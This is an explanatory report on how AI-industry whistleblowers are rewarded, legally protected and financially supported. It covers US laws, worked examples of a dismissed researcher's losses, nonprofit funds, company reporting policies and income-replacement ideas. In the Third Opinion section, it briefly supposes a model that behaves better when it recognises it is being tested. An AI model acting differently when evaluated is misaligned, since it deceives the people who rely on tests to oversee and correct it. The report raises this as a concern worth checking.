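The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. Whistleblowers do not have to work for the company they report, and they can stay anonymous if they file through a lawyer. In its 2024 financial year the SEC awarded about $255 million to 47 people. If a researcher exposed a fraud and the SEC collected a $50 million penalty, the researcher would receive between $5 million and $15 million, more than the $2 million in equity that the hypothetical researcher in the first section would forfeit.

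The False Claims Act also pays whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers. It has brought in about $85 billion since Senator Grassley strengthened it in 1986, according to *Grassley Celebrates National Whistleblower Appreciation Day* (2026), a statement from his office. That total includes cases without a whistleblower. The Act could matter more to AI workers as their companies sell more to the government. If a company won a Pentagon contract by inventing safety test results, an employee could sue and claim a share of the recovery.

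Neither programme rewards a warning about AI safety unless it also exposes fraud or another violation the programme covers. Some AI frauds are too small to qualify for an award, which requires $1 million in sanctions. The Legal 500 mentions two investment advisers that paid $400,000 between them to settle SEC charges of exaggerating their use of AI. Grassley's AI bill, SB 53 and the EU Directive offer no rewards.

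The SEC's model would be hard to copy for AI safety even where a law allows fines. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a 30 per cent reward for reporting one violation would be at most $300,000. Under the SEC's rules, the whistleblower would get nothing, because the SEC pays rewards only when penalties exceed $1 million. Gitau and colleagues propose fines for retaliation of up to 1 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that would be up to $200 million, enough to fund large rewards, but their proposal does not give the whistleblower a share.

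Rewards can attract weak claims, as their opponents fear. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people. But the SEC pays only for information that leads to a sanction, so most people have little reason to invent a claim, and the studies discussed earlier found no sign that False Claims Act rewards produced a wave of baseless cases.

The objection is stronger for warnings about dangers that break no law. In a fraud case, a court or regulator decides whether the company lied. If a researcher warns that a model could help terrorists and no attack follows, the warning may have been wrong, the company may have fixed the problem, or the public may have been lucky. Someone would have to decide whether she deserved a reward, and she would have an incentive to exaggerate the danger. Rewards are therefore better suited to facts that an inspector can check, such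 as a hidden test result or an incident the company failed to report. RAISE and SB 53 already cover some of these facts, so a state could reward people who report them without judging anyone's predictions.

### The right to act together

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most American private-sector employees the right to act together to improve their pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union. Two colleagues who complain together about overtime are using this right, and so is an employee who speaks for colleagues. They can complain to a manager, a journalist or the public.

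The Act gives employees much less protection when they criticise their employer's product. In 1949 technicians in a contract dispute with a North Carolina television station handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes but didn't mention the dispute. The station dismissed them, and in 1953 the US Supreme Court upheld the dismissals. A group of AI researchers who publicly call their company's model dangerous could lose their case for a similar reason. They would have a stronger case if they demanded something that affects their own work, such as more time for safety tests or the right to refuse a project.

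The Act excludes independent contractors, so it does not protect self-employed labellers on platforms such as Outlier. It also excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgment to hire, discipline, assign or direct other employees on the company's behalf. This depends on a person's duties rather than their title, so a "senior engineer" who decides who works on what may be a supervisor, and a "research lead" who only advises colleagues may still be protected. Managers who help set company policy are not protected either. The exclusions for supervisors and managers cover many of the senior people whose names persuade others to sign a letter.

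Employees who suffer retaliation have six months to complain to the National Labor Relations Board. The board's lawyers bring the case for free, which makes the National Labor Relations Act useful to people without savings. If the employees win, they normally get their jobs back along with their lost pay, minus what they earned elsewhere. But appeals by the employer and vacancies on the board can delay the payment.

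### What one dismissed researcher would receive

The hypothetical researcher described earlier earns $25,000 a month and has $2 million in shares that would vest over the next two years. She tests models for dangerous abilities. Her company plans to release a model that is very good at finding flaws in hospital software, and she thinks a criminal could use it to cause about a dozen deaths. No law forbids the release, and the company's published safety framework allows it. She warns her manager in writing and then tells the state Attorney General. Three weeks later the company dismisses her.

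She finds another job after six months, but it pays $10,000 a month less. If a court decides her case two years after the dismissal, she will have lost $330,000 in pay, $150,000 of it in the first six months and $180,000 in the next eighteen. She will also have lost the shares, which will be worth $2 million if their price has not changed. The table leaves out interest, tax, punitive damages and legal fees, and assumes she wins wherever the law protects her.

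| Law | Does it protect her warning? | Award if shares do not count | Award if shares count |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, if she works in California | No, because she expects fewer than 50 casualties | $0 | $0 |
| Section 740, if she works in New York | Probably | $330,000 | $2,330,000 |
| Federal bill, if Congress had passed it | Probably, unless the company responded well | $660,000 | $4,660,000 |
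| National Labor Relations Act | No, because she acted alone and about a product | $0 | $0 |
| SEC or False Claims Act reward | No, because there was no fraud | $0 | $0 |

In New York she could recover everything she lost, while in California she might get nothing for the same warning. Under the federal bill, her award could differ by $4 million depending on how a court treats her shares. A court might also take a middle course and award the value of the shares as ordinary damages without doubling it, which would give her $2.66 million.

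In the meantime, she could collect up to $11,700 in unemployment benefit over her six months without work, because California pays at most $450 a week. Her living expenses over the same period would be $60,000. After paying those and a $50,000 legal bill, she would still have about $300,000 of her $400,000 in savings, so she could afford to wait for the judgment. But after eight months her employer might offer her $150,000 to drop the case and never criticise the company. Many people would accept that rather than wait another sixteen months for an even chance of winning $330,000, which is worth $165,000 on average.

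An early court order could help her more than a large award. If she had expected 60 deaths from a single attack in which the model acted without human supervision, SB 53 would probably have protected her. If a judge sent her back to work after two months and her shares started vesting again, she would lose only $50,000 in pay and about $167,000 in shares. She could also see from inside the company whether it had fixed the problem.

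A GlobalLogic rater earning $2,770 a month would have far less money at stake and could wait far less time for a judgment. Two months out of work would cost her $5,540 in pay, and an award of double back pay under the federal bill would be $11,080. If the judgment took two years, one month's savings would run out about 23 months before it.

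## Funds and organisations that carry part of the cost

A court award can arrive years after a dismissed worker's savings run out. The nonprofits LASST, Psst and The Signals Network can pay some of the bills in the meantime. A fourth, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), helps insiders find out whether a worry is justified before they risk anything. Grants can pay for a lawyer and perhaps a few months' rent, but they are far too small to replace a frontier researcher's shares. AI companies could remove some of the costs that charities can't afford.

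### Three funds

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) is a New York nonprofit that the litigator Tyler Whitmer founded in 2024. According to AIWI's *LASST*, the nonprofit's legal defence fund pays for lawyers, court fees and technical experts in American cases about AI safety. It supports employees, contractors and other insiders, as well as relatives and journalists who help them. Whistleblowers do not have to prove financial need, which helps researchers whose wealth is in shares they can't sell. LASST's lawyers also give free advice before a disclosure.

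AIWI's profile does not give the fund's size, its donors or the number of people it has helped. It is unclear whether the fund is still open. AIWI lists it as available, but Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, a directory entry last changed in April 2026, marks it inactive. Anyone counting on a grant may want to ask LASST first.

Psst helps current and former tech workers worldwide. *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025) reports that it had five employees and a network of lawyers who worked for free or for a share of any award. Its money came from individual donors and an unnamed private tech foundation. Psst received about 100 requests in its first year, according to GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*. One came from Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, who accuses Meta of ignoring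 serious flaws in the app. Psst found him an employment lawyer who took the case at no cost to him.

The Signals Network has supported whistleblowers in many industries since 2017. According to its *Impact Report 2025* (2026), it received 556 requests for help in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before, and supported 79 people. About 11 per cent of the cases came from tech and AI, according to its *2025 in focus*, so it probably helped about nine people in those industries. Another 220 people asked for help in the first three months of 2026.

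Its budget for the year to June 2026 set aside $105,000 for the whole protection programme, or about $1,300 for each person it supported in 2025. In 2024 it gave direct financial support to only 13 of the 40 people it helped, according to The Signals Network's *EPIC Support to Whistleblowers* (2025). If the same share received money in 2025, the average grant could have been about $4,000 at most. The budget lists staff separately, so these figures exclude the free work of its own lawyers.

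| | LASST | Psst | The Signals Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | AI insiders and their supporters, for US legal matters | Current and former tech workers worldwide | Whistleblowers in many industries worldwide |
| Financial need | Whistleblowers need not prove it | Case by case | Case by case, taking assets into account |
| Legal costs | Yes | Yes, with limits on outside lawyers | Yes |
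| Living expenses | No | During proceedings | Short-term only |
| Security and mental health care | No | Yes | Yes |

The Signals Network spent about $243,000 more than it received in the year to June 2025, according to tax filings in ProPublica's *The Signals Network Inc*, and that year it considered cutting its protection programme, team and fund. A MacArthur Foundation grant of $600,000 over three years has since helped, but the organisation still can't take on everyone who asks for help.

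### Matching people who share a worry

Psst also runs an encrypted "Safe", where a worker can deposit a concern without deciding to go public. According to Applied Social Media Lab's *Selfhood in the Shadows*, the system first checks that the report comes from a real insider, then keeps it encrypted until enough other people have reported on the same company and subject. This means that nobody has to go first, as with a staff letter that needs a quorum.

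In 2025, Psst's staff still matched reports themselves. Jennifer Gibson, one of its founders, told TIME that she wanted software to take over, so that even she would see a report only after a match. By the end of the first year, 55 employees had used the Safe and Psst had found at least one match. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away.

Matches are rare because at least two people with the same worry have to use the same service. Suppose five engineers at one company know about the same danger. If each has a 2 per cent chance of using the Safe, the chance that at least two do is about 1 in 260, and if each has a 20 per cent chance, it is about 1 in 4. The Safe would therefore work far better if it were widely known. Even then, a match does little to hide two sources if only five people knew about the danger.

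### Checking a worry before acting on it

AIWI's Third Opinion service is for insiders who aren't sure they have seen anything wrong. They send a question through Tor, software that hides a user's location, and leave out confidential information. AIWI and the insider choose independent experts together. AIWI puts the question to the experts and passes back their answers, so the experts never learn who asked. If the insider is still worried, AIWI introduces them to lawyers and funds.

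A researcher might notice, for example, that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. She could ask the experts whether published models do the same and how worrying they find it, without naming her employer. If their answer settles the matter, she could keep her job and the company could avoid an unjustified scandal. But the experts can't see the company's logs, and they may give a vague answer if she leaves out details to protect confidential information.

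AIWI operates under a German whistleblower charity, Whistleblower-Netzwerk. AIWI's description of itself does not list any funders or give the number of people who have used its Third Opinion service, so it is hard to judge how well the service works.

### What a grant would pay for

Legal fees in a retaliation case commonly run from $20,000 to $200,000, according to AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*. The invented researcher in the first section had a $50,000 legal bill and lost $2.2 million in total by resigning. Suppose she has only $40,000 in the bank because the rest of her wealth is in vested shares she can't sell.

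| Her loss | Amount | Could a grant cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal bill | $50,000 | Yes, from any of the three funds |
| Six months' living expenses | $60,000 | Perhaps, from Psst or The Signals Network |
| The rest of six months' pay | $90,000 | Not among the costs the funds list |
| Forfeited equity | $2,000,000 | Not among the costs the funds list |

Grants could cover at most $110,000, or 5 per cent of what she loses, but she can get through the six months with less. If LASST pays her legal bill, her own $40,000 lasts four months, and another $20,000 would cover the other two. Including the legal bill, she would need $70,000 in grants, less than a thirtieth of her loss.

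She might still have trouble getting them. LASST prefers to pay after a client has incurred an expense, though it can pay in advance when it has to. The Signals Network can process an application in a day or two, but it considers an applicant's assets and might count the shares she can't sell. The $20,000 would also use up almost a fifth of its annual protection budget.

The invented labeller needs only $300 to get through her second month without work. If she lives in Kenya, LASST's fund can't help her, but the other two work worldwide. AIWI says organisations on its list have supported people including Daniel Motaung, the moderator who sued Meta.

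Both women would have to decide whether to speak before knowing if they would get a grant. The Signals Network's *How we support whistleblowers* warns that nobody can "reasonably rely on the availability of any support services in advance". In 2025 the network supported about one in seven of the people who asked. This uncertainty makes the money more useful to people who have already spoken than to those still deciding. A fund could change that by hearing an insider's plan in confidence and promising her a fixed sum in writing before she acts. It would have to keep that money in reserve, so it could help fewer people at once.

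### Published policies and outcomes

AIWI launched its Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025. It asks AI companies to first publish their whistleblowing policies, and then publish how many reports they receive and what happens to those reports. More than 35 organisations and scholars have signed.

| Company | Response |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Published a three-page policy in October 2024 and a 13-page one in January 2026 |
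| Anthropic | Published a narrower policy, on breaches of its own rules for developing dangerous models |
| xAI | Confirmed in 2025 that it had a policy, but had not published it by January 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Had not published a policy by January 2026 |
| Meta | Had not published a policy by January 2026 |
| Mistral | Had not published a policy when the campaign began |

One company, which AIWI has not named, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said he was still trying to work with the company. Alphabet and Meta did not answer Transformer's questions about publishing their policies.

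OpenAI's new policy treats AI safety as a separate category of concern. The company promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30. In some cases, including those about retaliation, it also promises to check on the person again 30 to 45 days after closing the case. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI found that the policy met eight of its 13 recommendations at least partly. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when it received the recommendations, so the campaign can't be credited with all of the changes.

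AIWI also found that the policy describes no way to appeal and leaves unclear whether employees could enforce its promises in court. The policy was in force when OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni nine months later, but it has not helped outsiders judge whether the company retaliated.

Outcome figures would be more useful. AIWI's August 2025 comparison, *AI Companies*, found that none of the six companies published any, and OpenAI's 2026 policy does not promise them. The number of reports alone would be hard to interpret, because a company with none may have no problems or staff who are afraid to report them. A company could also publish how many reports led to a change and how many of the people who made them still worked there a year later. Small companies would have to combine several years' figures to avoid identifying anyone.

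Until such figures exist, employees have reason to be careful. AIWI cites research in which people who reported internally accounted for more than 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under American federal whistleblower laws. Most whistleblowers report internally first, so this does not show that internal reports are riskier than external ones. Employees would be sensible to see an independent lawyer before making a serious report, since the company's lawyers represent the company.

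### Pay, contracts and share sales

A company could pay its safety evaluators entirely in cash. Suppose the researcher received $1 million a year in cash instead of the $1 million in shares that vest each year. She would not lose money if she found a fault that delayed a release and lowered the share price. Even after tax, one year of this pay would cover her living expenses for several years. She would also no longer have unvested shares that give her more reason to stay as their price rises.

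If the evaluator were paid in cash instead of shares, she would still give up $1 million a year by resigning, so the change would help her judge impartially more than it would help her leave. Some evaluators would refuse the swap because they expect the shares to rise. The company might have to pay them extra, and it would have to let them sell the shares they already own. A bonus for meeting release dates would bring the conflict of interest back.

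Cancelling gagging clauses is much cheaper. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all promised not to enforce some of theirs, but a signed release for every current and former employee would be safer. The release should also cover any clause that keeps the agreement itself secret, so that recipients can tell their colleagues. Confidentiality terms can stay, as long as they make a clear exception for protected disclosures.

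Letting former staff sell shares on the same terms as current staff could help some researchers more than any grant. The researcher with $40,000 in the bank also has $2 million in vested shares. If she could sell 5 per cent of them, she would have another $100,000 before tax, more than the $70,000 she needed from charity. A fair sale would give former staff the same limits and dates as current staff, and the same priority when investors want to buy fewer shares than people offer.

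### Replacing income

A fund could also pay people a regular income after they speak out. Supporting ten researchers for a year at $10,000 a month each would cost $1.2 million, more than The Signals Network's whole budget of $738,000 for the year to June 2026. The same $1.2 million would support more than 300 labellers for a year at $300 a month each. A fund with limited money should therefore cover basic living expenses, whatever people earned before. That would also make it harder to accuse a whistleblower of speaking out for the money.

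A bridging fellowship would pay someone to do research or write for six months or a year after they leave their job. It would also prevent a gap in their CV and give them colleagues, and a host that can sponsor visas could help a foreign researcher stay in the country. The Signals Network already helps whistleblowers look for fellowships and jobs. A programme that selects fellows only once a year is little use to someone who has suddenly lost their job. Selectors could instead approve candidates while they are still employed and let them start whenever they need to.

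A guaranteed job offer would help even more, because if the researcher knew she could start a new job within a month, she would need $10,000 for living expenses instead of $60,000. Microsoft's offer to hire all of OpenAI's staff in 2023 shows how much such a promise can strengthen a threat to resign. But Microsoft was a huge company that wanted those people. A small nonprofit could honour a promise to three researchers but not to 300, and if a competitor made the promise, the old employer could easily use it to discredit the critic.

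Strike funds suit people who plan to act together. If 500 employees each paid in $200 a month for a year, the fund would hold $1.2 million. An equal split would give each of them $2,400, about a week of the researcher's living expenses. The fund would last much longer if well-paid staff agreed to leave the money for contractors and colleagues with debts.

Insurance against dismissal for raising a concern could be expensive, because the people most likely to buy it are those already planning to speak out. If 1,000 employees bought a policy that paid $120,000 on such a dismissal, and 1 per cent of them claimed each year, the insurer would need $1,200 from each, plus its own costs. If the only buyers were 50 people planning to speak out, and a third of them lost their jobs, the price would rise to $40,000. The insurer would also have to decide why each person was dismissed, which nobody outside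 OpenAI has managed to do for its three researchers.

Covering a whole workforce from the day people are hired would solve the first problem. The insurer could avoid arguments about motives by paying anyone who loses their job within a year of making a formal report. Some people who expected to be laid off might then file a weak report, but a modest payment and a few months' wait before cover begins would make this less tempting. Pre-approved fellowships are probably the best of these ideas to start with, because they can begin with a few people and do not require a judge or an insurer to decide who was right.

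### Who decides, and who pays the deciders?

All three funds choose their cases themselves. Some selection is necessary because they receive more requests than they can pay for and some of the claims will be wrong. The decision is easiest for early legal advice, since a person needs a lawyer whether or not her worry is justified. A year's income is a bigger commitment, so a fund should publish its criteria and let an outside panel review refusals.

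The organisations also have their own views. According to its fundraising page, LASST helped organise a coalition against OpenAI's restructuring plan and helped write a court brief for Encode. It concentrates on catastrophic risks, so a labeller with a complaint about unpaid wages would probably have to look elsewhere. The Signals Network was founded partly by journalists and defines a whistleblower as someone who has disclosed information publicly or is thinking of doing so, so it may be less suitable for an employee who only wants to approach a regulator.

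Donors could have an influence too. The Signals Network's supporters include the New York Times Company, which sued OpenAI over copyright in 2023, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI. In *Donors and Financials*, the network reserves the right to refuse money that might undermine its independence. These facts don't show that a donor has steered a disclosure. MacArthur's $600,000 is for general operations, which gives the donor less say than a grant for one case would. Outsiders can't check for conflicts of interest at Psst without knowing which foundation funds it.

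AI companies worry that support for whistleblowers will encourage people to leak trade secrets. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections on these grounds, according to The Information. Money does lower the financial risk of leaking, even when the leak is careless. The funds try to prevent such leaks by refusing to support illegal disclosures. All three also tell people not to use work devices, and The Signals Network and Psst ask them to leave documents out of the first message.

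Early advice probably prevents more careless leaks than it causes. Someone who can't get an answer inside the company and can't afford a lawyer may send a journalist a whole folder when two pages would have been enough. *Launching Third Opinion* gives a similar reason for offering the service, which is that insiders may leak simply to find out whether their concern is real. A lawyer can tell a researcher which documents she can legally share and with whom, and may advise her to say nothing yet. The Signals Network reports that some of the people it helped in 2025 decided not to go ahead.
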